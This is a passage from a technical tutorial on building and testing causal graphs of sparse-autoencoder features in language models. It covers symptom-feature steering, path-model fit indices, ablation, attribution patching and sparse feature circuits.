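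Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Psychopathological Computations in Large Language Models*, followed features across responses and intervened on them. They started from psychologist and co-author Denny Borsboom's theory that a mental disorder is a network of symptoms that keep one another active. In people, guilt may cause low mood, which causes hopelessness, which causes more guilt. The researchers wanted to know whether features for such symptoms form similar loops in language models.

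They chose six symptoms of depression and six opposing symptoms of mania, for example guilt and lack of remorse. An ordinary SAE might have no feature for some of these, so they trained a supervised version. It learns to reconstruct the average of the activations over a sentence's tokens, and its first 12 features also learn to classify sentences by symptom. Other language models wrote and labelled the training sentences. For Qwen3-32B, the classification scores (F1, which combines precision and recall) range from 0.83 to 1.00.

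#### The task

Twelve models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families answered the same 30 questions about their mood, self-image and behaviour at each of 50 steps. The prompt for each question included the other 29 questions with the model's answers from the previous step, in random order. It left out the model's earlier answers to the same question, so the model couldn't copy them, and it contained nothing older than one step.

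During steps 1 to 25, they steered the model towards one symptom, but only while it answered the four questions closest to that symptom. For depressed mood, these were the questions on depressed mood, affect, energy and motivation. From step 26 they stopped steering and recorded whether the activations persisted.

To estimate the arrows, they applied J-PCMCI+ with nonlinear independence tests and allowed only links from one step to the next. They then fitted a small neural network to predict each feature from the previous step and used its average slope as the strength of each arrow.

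In Qwen3-32B, steering towards one symptom also raised related ones, and many of them stayed high after steering stopped. Depression and mania features formed separate clusters, with dense positive arrows and loops inside each and sparser, mostly weak or negative arrows between them. The larger of the 12 models had denser graphs and more persistent activations.

#### Influence through text

The direction of these arrows is better supported than in the other two studies, because the steps have a fixed order and the researchers changed some of the features themselves. But only text passes from one step to the next. Suppose an arrow runs from depressed mood to guilt. At one step, the depressed-mood feature is active and the model writes gloomy answers. At the next step, the model reads those answers in a new forward pass and writes something that activates the guilt feature. The arrow does not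 correspond to any connection between the features inside a single pass.

A loop between two symptoms therefore means that gloomy answers lead to more gloomy answers. A useful control would give an unsteered model 29 gloomy answers written by a person. If the symptom features rose just as much, the arrows would describe how the model continues gloomy text, whoever wrote it.

The text also carries far more information than 12 numbers. Its general tone, for example, can persist from step to step and influence several features at different times, which would make it a hidden common cause of a kind that J-PCMCI+ cannot account for. The measurements may also cause part of the clustering, because one sentence can express several symptoms, and sentences in the training data often had more than one label. The prompt encourages such answers too, by presenting the model as an AI agent capable of subjective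 experience and instructing it to describe that experience.

#### Alternative explanations

Lee and colleagues discuss three other accounts of their results. They accept that the models may be matching patterns in their training text, but say this is compatible with their own account because the matching still needs some internal mechanism. The second account is that the models may be playing a persona, but they object that personas are too loosely defined to yield falsifiable predictions. The third is that the models simply keep their text coherent.

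Lee and colleagues argue against coherence with a separate experiment, in which they told models to answer normally and neutrally after prompts that had activated either one symptom or several. At equal levels of activation, the larger models corrected themselves less when several symptoms were active. Lee and colleagues reason that single-symptom prompts are more coherent, so coherence should have made them harder to correct. Single-symptom prompts were harder to correct in most of the models with fewer than 4 billion parameters.

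That argument depends on what counts as coherent. A speaker who is sad, guilty and pessimistic is a more complete and familiar character than one who is only guilty, so the combination might well be harder to drop for a model that keeps its text consistent. A larger model would probably also be better at recognising such a character and keeping to it. Lee and colleagues concede that their experiments don't cleanly rule out every alternative, and they don't claim that the models feel distress.

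## Checking model fit before reading coefficients

A path coefficient estimates an effect only if the model is right. Every path model implies a correlation for each pair of features, and if these differ from the observed correlations by more than chance allows, the model is wrong. It may lack an arrow, omit a hidden common cause, or fit a straight line to a curved relation.

Omitting an arrow often distorts a coefficient elsewhere in the graph. In the three-feature data, the coefficient of B → C is 0.50 in the chain A → B → C, but 0.3125 when the model also includes A → C. If A → C is real and there are no hidden causes, omitting it inflates the B → C coefficient by 60%. The coefficient of 0.50 looks plausible by itself, but the chain implies a correlation of 0.30 between A and C, while their correlation in the data is 0.50.

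### Degrees of freedom and fit indices

A model over p features has p(p + 1)/2 variances and covariances to reproduce. Its *degrees of freedom* (df) are that number minus the number of quantities the researcher estimates. The chain has six variances and covariances and five quantities to estimate: the variance of A, two error variances and two path coefficients. The one remaining degree of freedom corresponds to the missing arrow between A and C, which implies that A and C are unrelated among prompts with the same value of B.

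Most programs fit path models by maximum likelihood, which minimises the discrepancy

F = ln|Σ| − ln|S| + tr(SΣ⁻¹) − p

where S is the observed covariance matrix, Σ is the implied one, and the vertical bars denote determinants. F is zero when the two matrices are equal. The common measures of fit are:

- **Chi-square**: χ² = (N − 1)F, where N is the number of independent prompts. Song and Hong (2026), in *Reference-State Bootstrap Correction and Kernel Characterization of Residual-Based Fit Indices*, multiply by N instead, which makes little difference in large samples.
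- **RMSEA** (root mean square error of approximation): √((χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))), the misfit per degree of freedom.
- **CFI** (comparative fit index): 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ₀² − df₀), where χ₀² and df₀ belong to a baseline model in which no features correlate.
- **Residual correlation**: the observed correlation of two features minus the implied one.
- **SRMR** (standardised root mean square residual): the square root of the sum of squared residual correlations divided by p(p + 1)/2.

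In the RMSEA and CFI, a negative value of χ² − df counts as zero. The results below are for the chain with 500 independent prompts. The limits are those used in *Predicting speech-in-noise ability with static and dynamic auditory figure-ground analysis*, a 2025 hearing study that follows common practice.

| Measure | Calculation for the chain | Result | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| χ² (1 df) | 499 × ln(0.48 / 0.44) | 43.4 | 3.84 at the 5% level |
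| RMSEA | √(42.4 / 499) | 0.29 | 0.06 or less |
| CFI | 1 − 42.4 / 406.7 | 0.896 | Above 0.95 |
| SRMR | √(0.20² / 6) | 0.08 | 0.08 or less |
| Residual correlation of A and C | 0.50 − 0.30 | 0.20 | |

If the chain were correct, a χ² this large would occur in fewer than one sample in ten billion. With only 40 prompts, the same correlations would give a χ² of 3.4, and the chain would pass the test.

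A researcher can also test each missing arrow separately. *Multilevel testing of constraints induced by structural equation modeling* (Marrelec and Giron, 2024) proposes a method for brain imaging that lists every conditional independence a graph implies and checks each one against the data. The chain implies only one, a partial correlation of zero between A and C given B. The observed value is 0.29 (95% interval 0.21 to 0.37). In a larger graph, separate tests are more useful than a single χ² because they indicate which missing arrows the data contradict.

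### Why the indices disagree

The RMSEA of 0.29 is far too high, the CFI of 0.896 is somewhat too low, and the SRMR is about at its limit. All three summarise the same residual of 0.20, but each is relative to something different.

The RMSEA divides the misfit by the degrees of freedom, and the chain has only one, so the division doesn't reduce the misfit. The CFI compares the chain with a model without any correlations, whose χ² is 409.7. The chain removes about 90% of that misfit because it reproduces two of the three correlations exactly. The SRMR averages the one nonzero residual with five zeros. Three of those zeros come from the variances, which this model always reproduces. Averaging over the three correlations alone would give 0.115.

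Brain studies show the same pattern. *Right hippocampal volume and attenuated psychotic symptoms distinguish subgroups of youth* (2026) fitted the same connectivity model to each participant and found an average RMSEA of 0.17, SRMR of 0.07 and CFI of 0.86. The fit was excellent for only 5.2% of participants under the study's rule, which required at least three of four indices to meet their thresholds.

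In a larger graph, all three indices can look good despite a serious error. Suppose the chain is part of an otherwise correct 20-feature graph with 100 degrees of freedom. The SRMR is then √(0.04 / 210) = 0.014. The χ² would be about 142, since the other 99 constraints add about 1 each by chance, so the RMSEA is 0.03. Both values look excellent, although the coefficient of B → C is as wrong as before. The χ² test still rejects the model, because 142 exceeds the 5% limit of 124. *Characterizing Unsystematic Dispersion of Misfit in Structural Equation Models* (Meyer, 2025) notes that good global fit cannot guarantee that each hypothesis in a model is valid.

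Song and Hong constructed two wrong models with the same degrees of freedom and the same CFI, 0.980. But a version of the CFI based only on residual correlations was 0.986 for one and 0.994 for the other, because the conventional CFI weights residuals differently. They recommend examining individual residuals alongside the summary indices.

### Good fit with the wrong arrows

All the models below are compatible with the layer order. The chain model fails the fit check, but the models that pass give different estimates of the effect of B.

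| Model of the three features | df | χ² | Predicted change in C when B rises by one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1 | 43.4 | 0.50 |
| A → B and A → C only | 1 | 43.4 | 0 |
| Chain plus A → C | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Chain with correlated errors of B and C | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |

The last two models have no degrees of freedom, so neither could have fit these data poorly, and their perfect fit is no evidence for their arrows. Steering B can distinguish between them. If raising B by one standard deviation raises C by about 0.3 standard deviations, the result is consistent with the model that has the A → C arrow. A rise of about 0.8 favours the model with the hidden cause, and no rise would count against every model here that contains B → C.

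Any model with as many free quantities as correlations fits the data perfectly, provided it can reproduce the observed values, so a perfect fit does not favor one such model over another. Researchers sometimes treat this kind of fit as an achievement. For example, *Integrative Processing of Touch and Affect in Social Perception*, a brain-imaging study, explains that a model with no degrees of freedom is "just-identified" and concludes that such a model "provides the best solution to describe the data".

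A wrong model can also pass a test that it could have failed. Suppose the correlations had been 0.60, 0.50 and 0.30, exactly as the chain implies, and that B accurately detects a plural subject, but later layers get that information from elsewhere in the residual stream and don't use what B's direction adds. The chain would still pass, with a χ² of about 1 on 1 degree of freedom whatever the number of prompts, even though changing B would have no effect on C.

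*Shame for disrespecting evidence* (Hayduk, 2014) describes another way this can happen. A researcher can start with a model that has no degrees of freedom and delete the arrows whose coefficients are near zero. The resulting model has degrees of freedom and fits well, but the remaining arrows may still point the wrong way. Sparse regression builds a graph in a similar way, though feature researchers can at least use the layer order to rule out backward arrows. The rat study *Medial temporal pathways for contextual learning* found that reversing some arrows between brain regions did not change the fit, and it drew those arrows with two heads.

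If features can be hidden, there are infinitely many candidate graphs because, as Dong and colleagues point out, one can always add another hidden variable to a graph without changing what it implies for the measured ones. A likelihood score can rank candidate graphs by how well they fit, but the top-ranked graph may still not fit the data. For example, among the two-arrow graphs of the three features, the chain is wrong even though it fits much better than A → C ← B, which has a χ² of 222.7.

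### What is unusual about feature activations

The usual χ² test assumes that the variables are jointly normal and the observations independent. SAE features violate both assumptions, often severely.

**Sparse activations.** Feature activations are never negative and are mostly zero. If two features each have an activation of 1 on 10 of 500 prompts and 0 on the rest, and they are active together on 5 prompts, their correlation is 0.49. One more shared prompt raises it to 0.59, and one fewer lowers it to 0.39. The normal-theory standard error is only 0.034, so a change of one prompt would count as a difference of three standard errors in the test.

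Sparse data also hide suppression. If the same two features are never active together, perhaps because one always suppresses the other, their correlation is only −0.02, the lowest possible value for features this rare. A model that omits the suppression would therefore leave a residual of −0.02, which would be negligible by every fit index.

**TopK competition.** In a TopK dictionary, a feature can become active only if another becomes inactive. If all n features were equally likely to be active and otherwise unrelated, the correlation between whether one feature is active and whether another is would be −1/(n − 1). For the 256-feature dictionary of Meherab and colleagues, that is a harmless −0.004 on average. But the effect is much stronger between features that often rank close to the cutoff, and if exactly one of two features always takes the last place, their correlation is −1.

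This competition can also create arrows between layers. Suppose feature A in an early layer raises B₁ in a later layer, and B₁ takes B₂'s place among the top k. A regression will show A suppressing B₂, and ablating A will make B₂ active again, even if A had no effect on the information B₂ detects. A researcher can check for this by recording each feature's value before the TopK selection.

Tokens from the same text are not independent, because they share a topic, a style and an author. Suppose 500 texts supply 100 tokens each, and the product of two features' deviations from their averages has a correlation of 0.05 between tokens of the same text. The variance of the estimated covariance is then 1 + 99 × 0.05, or about 6, times as large as it would be for independent tokens, so the 50,000 tokens estimate the covariance only as precisely as about 8,400 independent ones would. A 5% fit test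 that treats the tokens as independent then rejects a correct model with one degree of freedom about 42% of the time.

It is easy to run a language model on more text, so N can grow until the χ² test detects almost any misfit. If a single missing arrow corresponds to a partial correlation of 0.02, then 100,000 independent observations give a χ² of 40 on 1 degree of freedom. This is close to the chain's 43.4, but the RMSEA is 0.02 instead of 0.29. A partial correlation of 0.02 is probably trivial for two features that are each active on half the prompts, but if each is active on only 2% of prompts, a partial correlation of that magnitude can mean that the two are never active together.

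Large samples also tend to mix different kinds of text. Hayduk notes that a structural equation model assumes all cases respond to the same causes, and that this assumption is less likely to hold as N grows. In a language model, thresholds and attention can make one feature's influence on another differ between French prose and computer code, so a single linear equation fitted to both may describe neither correctly.

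The formula for F contains ln|S|, which is undefined when the observed covariance matrix S has a determinant of zero. This happens when there are more features than independent prompts, or when a feature never varies in the sample. In either case, the ordinary χ² can't be computed. Meherab and colleagues report that constant TopK features made their correlation calculation fail, so they treat the figure that depends on it as qualitative evidence only.

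### Better tests for feature data

Robust versions of χ² correct for data that aren't normal. The best-known, by Albert Satorra and Peter Bentler, divides χ² by a factor estimated from the data, so that the result averages close to the degrees of freedom when the model is correct. If the factor were 3, the chain's χ² would fall from 43.4 to 14.5, and the chain would still fail. The correction doesn't account for dependence between tokens.

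Resampling can address both problems. The version that Song and Hong build on first transforms the data so that their correlations exactly match those the model implies. It then draws many new samples from the transformed data, refits the model to each and records how much misfit occurs even when the model is right. Researchers working with features should resample whole documents instead of single tokens, so that each new sample keeps the dependence within texts.

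Song and Hong used this procedure to correct two fit indices for sampling error, which reduced the root mean square error of those indices by 62 to 87% across 18 simulated conditions. Their main non-normal condition had a skewness of 2 and an excess kurtosis of 7. A feature with an activation of 1 on 2% of prompts and 0 on the rest has a skewness of 6.9 and an excess kurtosis of 45, so their results may not apply to such features. The transformation also replaces each variable with a mixture of all of them, which turns exact zeros into small positive and negative values. Before relying on the method, a researcher should simulate sparse data from a known graph and check how often the test rejects that graph.

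Arrows selected with a penalty should be re-estimated by ordinary regression before any test of fit, because the penalty itself causes misfit. With the lasso penalty of 0.1 used earlier, the three-feature model with all three arrows has coefficients of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. These imply correlations of 0.50, 0.375 and 0.375, which leave residuals of 0.10, 0.125 and 0.125 in a model that should fit perfectly. Re-estimation removes these residuals. If the researcher chose the arrows using the same prompts as the test, the fit will look too good, so the test should use new documents.

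*Held-out prediction* also guards against overfitting by estimating each equation on some documents and measuring R², the share of a feature's variance the equation predicts, on others. For the three features, B alone predicts 25% of C's variance, and A and B together predict 31%. An improvement of that size on new documents would be evidence against the chain.

R² does not measure whether the arrows are right, though. A correct chain with coefficients of 0.60 and 0.50 would also predict only 25% of the variance of C, because most of what drives C lies outside the graph. A hidden common cause raises R² even when neither feature influences the other. Low R² in a well-fitting model means the graph accounts for little of what activates the feature, which a reader should know before treating the graph as an explanation.

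Residuals can reveal errors that the summary indices miss. For the earlier feature equal to max(0, x − 1), the errors of the best straight line don't correlate with x, but plotting them against x shows the bend. When measurements come in sequence, the errors should also be unrelated from one step to the next. *A posteriori model validation for the temporal order of directed functional connectivity* fitted a network to simulated brain data, and the fit indices were good even though the errors still depended on earlier errors. In its real data, 14 of 32 individual brain maps needed influences from two steps back as well as one. A feature graph over successive tokens could have the same fault, since attention can reach back much further than one token.

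Finally, a researcher should write down at least one rival model before seeing the fit. The most useful rival for B → C is a graph without that arrow in which an earlier feature drives both B and C. If both models fit about equally well, the data do not support reading the coefficient as an effect of B on C. If only the model with the arrow fits, that is some evidence for the arrow, because the rival could also have fit.

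### The dispute over cutoffs

The limits in the earlier table come largely from Hu and Bentler (1999), *Cutoff Criteria for Fit Indexes in Covariance Structure Analysis*. They simulated data from known models, fitted both right and wrong models to them, and looked for cutoffs that separated the two. They concluded that the existing rules of thumb needed changing for all but one of the indices they recommended.

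Researchers have since applied different limits. The chain's SRMR, 0.082 before rounding, is below the limit of 0.10 in *Structural Equation Modeling for Analyzing Erythrocyte Fatty Acids in Framingham*, just above the 0.08 in the hearing study, and well above the 0.05 in the study of touch. Critics also pointed out that many of Hu and Bentler's deliberately wrong models passed the new cutoffs.

A fixed cutoff can also reject correct models. A correct model with one degree of freedom has an RMSEA above 0.06 about 24% of the time at 100 prompts and about 9% of the time at 500. *The simulation-cum-ROC approach* (2025) therefore proposes setting a cutoff for each model by simulating data for that model and its plausible errors. This suits feature graphs well because the simulation can include sparse activations and dependent tokens.

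In 2007, the psychologist Paul Barrett argued that researchers should stop using fit indices to call a model acceptable. According to Hayduk, Barrett recommended "banning *ALL* such indices" for that purpose and called testing crucial. Hayduk, Cummings and colleagues (2007), in *Testing! testing! one, two, three*, replied that Barrett's recommendations were still seriously flawed. They also objected that he undervalued publishing failed models, which can discredit a theory.

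Hayduk's main argument is that the amount of misfit does not measure how wrong a model is. A model with a reversed arrow can fit perfectly, so one that also has a trivial error can fit almost perfectly. An RMSEA of 0.03 may therefore come from a small mistake or a large one. He concludes that researchers should investigate the source of any misfit beyond chance.

He also rejects the common complaint that every model fails if N is large enough. For a correct model, F shrinks in inverse proportion to N, so χ² stays near the degrees of freedom. For the chain, F stays near 0.087, so χ² rises from 43 at 500 prompts to 435 at 5,000. A χ² that keeps rising with N suggests a detectable fault in the model.

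That is correct as statistics, but it helps feature researchers less than it seems to, because they already know that a linear model of a transformer is wrong and that the test will reject it once there is enough data. If they discarded every rejected model, they would have no linear feature graphs left. Hayduk's advice to investigate still applies, because the residuals may show whether the fault is a slight nonlinearity in one relation or a missing cause of many features.

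A model passes an *equivalence test* if the data refute the hypothesis that its misfit is at least as large as some limit, so a larger sample makes it easier for a nearly correct model to pass. *Evaluating the Performance of Existing and Novel Equivalence Tests* (Beribisky, 2023) develops such tests for the RMSEA, CFI and SRMR. With 100,000 observations, a model with a χ² of 40 on 1 degree of freedom would easily pass an equivalence test with an RMSEA limit of 0.05. This solves the problem of sample size, but Hayduk's objection remains, since a model with a tiny misfit can still have a badly wrong arrow.

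### What a badly fitting model can still show

Neuroimagers have long faced the same difficulty because brain models with few regions often fit poorly. In 2006, Andrea Protzner and Anthony McIntosh argued that such a model can still reveal *differences* in effective connectivity between two tasks. They simulated two networks with different connection strengths, drew samples of 20, 60 and 100 cases, and fitted models with a region or some connections removed.

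Protzner and McIntosh found that poorly fitting models still detected differences between tasks. When they removed a connection whose effect could also travel through other regions, the total effects still showed the difference. When no other route existed, the model missed the difference on that connection but still detected the others. They concluded that comparisons between tasks are valid regardless of absolute fit, provided that the model's arrows are based on independent knowledge such as anatomy.

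A language model's layer order provides some of that independent knowledge, so comparing the same feature graph on two kinds of prompt could be informative even if the graph fits neither well. For example, the coefficient from a plural-noun feature to a plural-verb feature might be much larger in simple sentences than in sentences with a distracting noun.

Their result, however, covers only the kinds of error they simulated. Suppose B has no effect on C, but a hidden feature gives the errors of B and C a covariance of 0.20 on one set of prompts and 0 on the other. The regression coefficient is then 0.31 on the first set and 0 on the second, as if the arrow from B to C had changed. A change in the variance of A alone can also change a standardised coefficient, as an earlier example showed, so comparisons between prompt sets should use raw coefficients. Because the language model's weights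 are the same for both sets, any real difference in an effect must come from the model's nonlinearity.

### Which feature-graph studies report absolute fit

Three of the studies described so far fit equations to the activations of an existing set of features and present the result as a graph. None of their main texts includes an interpretable measure of how well the equations fit the data.

| Study | Equations for the arrows | What the main text reports | Absolute fit of the equations |
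|---|---|---|---|
| *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* | Lasso from each layer to the next | Wrong and missing arrows on test networks; effects of ablation; accuracy of classifiers | None |
| Meherab and colleagues | Linear model of 64 features in one layer | Training loss; loop penalty; their Causal Fidelity Score | Raw loss only |
| Lee and colleagues | A small neural network for each symptom feature | Average slopes; density of the graph; effects of steering | None |

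Yin and colleagues offer CircuitLasso only as a surrogate, so the fit has less to establish, but it should still predict the features it stands in for. For the SAE features of GPT-2 small, each regression has 32,768 possible predictors and 8,551 sentences. Without a penalty, it could almost certainly match every training sentence exactly, so only the error on new sentences would be informative. An ordinary χ² test is impossible for the whole graph but would be feasible for the paths in their published figure, which contain far fewer features than sentences.

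Meherab and colleagues come closest to checking model fit, reporting final losses of 2.92, 3.52 and 2.72 on their three datasets. But a loss of 2.92 would be excellent if a graph with no arrows had a loss of 30, and barely an improvement if it had a loss of 3. They also computed these losses on the examples used for fitting, and an unpenalised regression with 63 predictors and 300 examples explains about 21% of the variance of pure noise. Their smallest graph has 226 arrows among 2,016 pairs of features, so if it has no loops, about 1,790 pairs have no direct connection. Each of these missing connections can be tested, but the *Causal Fidelity Score* doesn't test any of them.

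Lee and colleagues write that their correlational and causal analyses "effectively summarize the unit activation dynamics", but they give no number in the main text to support this claim about fit. Their search method does check parts of the graph against the data as it runs, because it uses independence tests to remove links. One could also use their experiment for a demanding test by fitting the equations without the runs that steered towards guilt, starting them from the activations at step 25 of those runs, and checking whether they predict the next 25 steps.

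Graphs built from co-activation or from weights have no fit to report because they imply no correlations. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* evaluates feature circuits by consistency and specificity, which are useful but different from the fit of a path model. Absolute fit has also been debated in neuroimaging. *Distant functional connectivity for bimanual finger coordination declines with aging* lists the many available fit indices as an advantage of structural equation models over dynamic causal modelling, the main alternative for estimating effective connectivity.

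### A checklist for feature graphs

1. **State the models first.** Write down the features, the layer order, the arrows of interest and at least one rival graph that predicts a different effect for the same arrow.
2. **Prepare the data.** Count documents as the independent units. Leave out features that are active in too few documents for a stable correlation, and keep the number of features well below the number of documents. For a TopK dictionary, record values from before the selection as well.
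3. **Split by document.** Choose the arrows on one part of the documents. Re-estimate their coefficients without a penalty on a second part, and keep a third part for prediction.
4. **Count the degrees of freedom.** If there are none, perfect fit is no evidence for the arrows, and the choice between models needs an intervention or further assumptions.
5. **Test the overall fit.** Report χ² with a reference distribution obtained by resampling documents, together with the RMSEA, CFI and SRMR. Use simulated feature data to set the cutoffs.
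6. **Find the misfit.** List the largest residual correlations, test the missing arrows one by one, plot the errors against the predictors, and repeat the analysis for different kinds of text. For rare features, check how negative the correlation could have been.
7. **Measure held-out prediction.** Give R² for each equation on the third part of the documents, and compare it with a prediction from the feature's average alone.
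8. **Decide whether to read the coefficients.** If the misfit is large or unexplained, report the failure and revise the model, then test the revision on new documents. If the model passes, give the range of values that the coefficient takes in other models that fit as well.
9. **Choose an intervention.** Change the feature for which the surviving models disagree most, and record each model's prediction before running the experiment.

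## Measuring arrows by ablation and gradients

When several path models fit the same recordings, an intervention can help decide between them. A researcher runs the model on a prompt and records every feature's activation, then runs it again with one feature set to zero. The researcher then draws an arrow from the ablated feature to each later feature whose activation changed, and uses the size and sign of the change as the arrow's strength.

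### Ablating one feature at a time

*Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream* measures arrows by ablation for the text "Copyright (C", after which GPT-2 small gives a closing parenthesis a probability of 82.3%. It uses an SAE on the residual stream at each layer, ablates every feature in turn, and records how the next layer's features change. Each ablation subtracts only the feature's own contribution from the stream, so the reconstruction error stays in place. The strongest arrows form four chains: one of features for text inside parentheses, two of features for words that start with C, and one of features for acronyms.

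The researcher tested each chain by ablating all its features on a new prompt that matched the chain's apparent meaning. As a control, the researcher ablated a chain of the same length made up of the first feature in each dictionary.

| Chain | New prompt | Likeliest next token | Change with the chain ablated | Change with the control ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parentheses | A sentence about Lisp expressions | ")" (42.2%) | −42.2 points | −3.0 points |
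| C-words, first chain | "…a new report from C" | "NET" (14.9%) | −14.9 points | −14.8 points |
| C-words, second chain | The same | "NET" (14.9%) | −14.9 points | −14.9 points |
| Acronyms | "Foreign Direct Investment (F" | "DI" (99.9%) | −80.7 points | −1.5 points |

The results support the parentheses and acronym chains. Ablating either C-word chain removed "NET", but so did ablating the control, so that result is weak evidence of what these chains do. Most arrows within a chain join features with the same meaning in successive layers. The residual stream would carry such information forward anyway, so these arrows mainly show where it persists, not how the model computes anything new from it.

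Ablating one feature at a time can also miss a cause that has a backup. Suppose C equals the larger of A and B, and both are 4. Ablating either one leaves C at 4, so the graph shows no arrow into C, although ablating both would reduce C to 0.

### Freezing what lies between

Plain ablation measures total effects. To isolate direct effects, the researcher records each later feature's new value but passes its original value to the rest of the model. In the earlier example, where B = 2A + u and C = 0.5B − A + v, ablating A lowers B from 7 to 1. The researcher records the drop of 6 and restores B to 7 before the model computes C, so one run gives A's direct effects on both B and C.

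The method still needs one run for every active feature on every token. For Gemma-2-2B, Marks and colleagues chose dictionaries with about 100 active features per token. With one such dictionary at each of the 26 layers, a ten-token prompt would need about 26,000 runs, and averaging over 100 prompts would need 2.6 million. Regression needs only one run per prompt, but it estimates effects from associations.

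### Attribution patching

Gradients can approximate the effects of ablation with less compute. The gradient of an output with respect to an activation is the rate at which the output changes as the activation changes slightly. The algorithm used to train neural networks computes the gradients for all activations in one *backward pass*, which takes about as much compute as a few forward passes.

Let m be the output of interest, such as the difference between two logits, and let a be a feature's activation. If an intervention changes a to a′, Taylor's theorem gives

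m(a′) = m(a) + m′(a)(a′ − a) + ½m″(a)(a′ − a)² + …

Dropping every term after the second leaves

effect ≈ gradient × change in activation

This is *attribution patching*. The new value a′ can be zero, as in an ablation, or the feature's activation on a contrasting prompt. With a contrasting prompt, two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for every feature in the model.

The approximation fails where the gradient changes between a and a′, as it does at a threshold. The exact effect is the integral of the gradient along the way, so *integrated gradients* samples the gradient at several points between the two values and averages it. Marks and colleagues use ten points:

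effect ≈ (a′ − a) × (1/10) × Σ m′(a′ + (k/10)(a − a′)), for k = 0 to 9

For an output equal to max(0, a − 1), the two methods give:

| Change in a | True effect | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 3 | 2 | 0 | 2.1 |
| From 3 to 0 | −2 | −3 | −1.8 |

Attribution patching misses the effect completely in one direction and overstates it by half in the other. In the models Marks and colleagues studied, it was accurate for most features and error terms but underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients was much more accurate there, but it takes more compute because features in different layers need separate runs.

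If all the features in a layer move together along the path, integrated gradients also divides their joint effect between them. When a and b both rise from 0 to 1 in the earlier neuron max(0, a + b − 1), the output rises by 1 and each feature gets a score of 0.5, although raising either one alone would have left the output at 0.

### Scoring an arrow with the chain rule

The same approximation gives a score for an arrow from an earlier feature u to a later feature d. Marks and colleagues multiply three quantities:

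arrow score = (gradient of m with respect to d) × (gradient of d with respect to u, all nodes between them held fixed) × (change in u)

The middle factor is a direct effect per unit. The first factor converts the change in d into a change in the output.

Suppose m = 3C + B in the earlier example, and the contrasting prompt changes A from 3 to 0. One more unit of B raises m by 1 directly and by 1.5 through C, so the gradient with respect to B is 2.5. The arrow from A to B scores 2.5 × 2 × (−3) = −15, and the arrow from A to C scores 3 × (−1) × (−3) = 9. The two scores add up to −6, the exact effect on m of changing A from 3 to 0.

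The score is in units of the output, so it depends on which output the researcher chose. With m = B, the arrow from A to C would score zero, although A would suppress C just as strongly. A graph built this way can leave out true connections that don't affect the chosen output.

### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues apply these scores to pairs of sentences that differ in one respect. For "The teacher" and "The teachers", m is the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". They build the graph in four steps:

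1. Record the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks and the residual stream on both sentences, and write each as a sum of SAE features and a reconstruction error.
2. Estimate the effect on m of changing each feature and each error from its value on the first sentence to its value on the second.
3. Average the scores over many pairs, and keep the nodes whose scores exceed a threshold in absolute value.
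4. Score the arrows between the remaining nodes by the chain rule, and apply a second threshold.

A feature with the same activation on both sentences gets a score of zero, however much the model relies on it. The graph therefore shows why the model treats the two sentences differently, but not everything the model needs to produce a verb at all. When no natural contrast exists, Marks and colleagues compare each activation with zero instead.

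The reconstruction error at each location enters the graph as one *error node*, a whole vector without a label. Marks and colleagues treat this error as a constant when they compute the features' gradients. If the software instead treated it as h − ĥ, raising a feature would raise ĥ and lower the error by the same amount, so every feature's gradient would be zero.

#### Subject-verb agreement

They tested four sentence structures, including ones with a distracting noun between subject and verb, as in "The girl that the teacher sees". The published graph for that structure has 86 nodes in Pythia-70M and 223 in Gemma-2-2B. Both graphs show two routes from the subject to the verb. In one, features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and later features promote the matching verb form. In the other, features that detect the start and end of the clause help move the subject's number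 to the clause's last word, where the model has to choose a verb. Gemma also has features that stay active throughout a noun phrase and track the number of its main noun.

In both models, the graph for sentences with a prepositional phrase, such as "The secretaries near the cars", shares more than 85% of its features with the relative-clause graph, which suggests that the models handle the two structures similarly. But the graphs are far from complete, since Marks and colleagues set the thresholds by hand to keep the number of nodes manageable. With only the nodes of the relative-clause graphs left working, both models retain just 21% of their performance on the task (their faithfulness). A missing arrow may only mean that its score fell below the threshold.

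They also ran the method without choosing the behaviours in advance. They grouped passages from a large text collection by how similarly Pythia-70M processes them, and computed a graph for each of thousands of groups. The graph for a group of numbered lists combines features that detect a repeated pattern, such as "Chapter 3" after "Chapter 2", with more general features that advance a number or letter by one. In another group, the next word is "to" before a verb. Two mechanisms produce this apparently single behaviour, one for words that "to" can follow directly, as in "excited to", and another for objects, as in "asked us to".

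#### SHIFT

Marks and colleagues then used feature circuits to repair a classifier trained on the gender-biased set of Bias in Bios biographies described earlier. In their method, *SHIFT*, a person reads the features in the classifier's circuit and ablates those irrelevant to the task. In Pythia-70M, they judged 55 of 67 features irrelevant, including one that is active on words about women and promotes "husband" and "née". They kept a feature for "nurse" and "RN". In Gemma-2-2B, they removed 43 of 46 features.

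The table gives accuracy on a balanced test set, where a classifier that ignores gender would predict it correctly 50% of the time. The worst group is whichever of the four combinations of gender and profession has the lowest accuracy. The Gemma figures differ slightly from those Yin and colleagues obtained for SHIFT.

| Classifier | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
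|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 67.7% | 87.4% | 81.9% | 24.4% | 18.2% |
| Random features ablated | 61.8% | 67.3% | 87.5% | 82.3% | 24.4% | 18.0% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% | 54.0% | 51.5% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT, classifier retrained | 93.1% | 95.0% | 52.0% | 52.4% | 89.0% | 92.9% |
| Neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 65.1% | 73.2% | 84.3% | 41.5% | 5.6% |
| Trained on balanced labels | 93.0% | 95.0% | 49.4% | 50.6% | 91.9% | 93.1% |

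After retraining on the original biased data, SHIFT almost matches a classifier trained on balanced labels. Ablating random features has no effect, so the choice of features matters. Ablating neurons works much worse, even when they are selected using the balanced labels, because the neurons that respond to gender also help predict profession.

This is good evidence for the node scores and the human judgements of the features, but it is no evidence for the arrows, because a plain list of the same features would have led to the same ablations.

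### Attribution graphs

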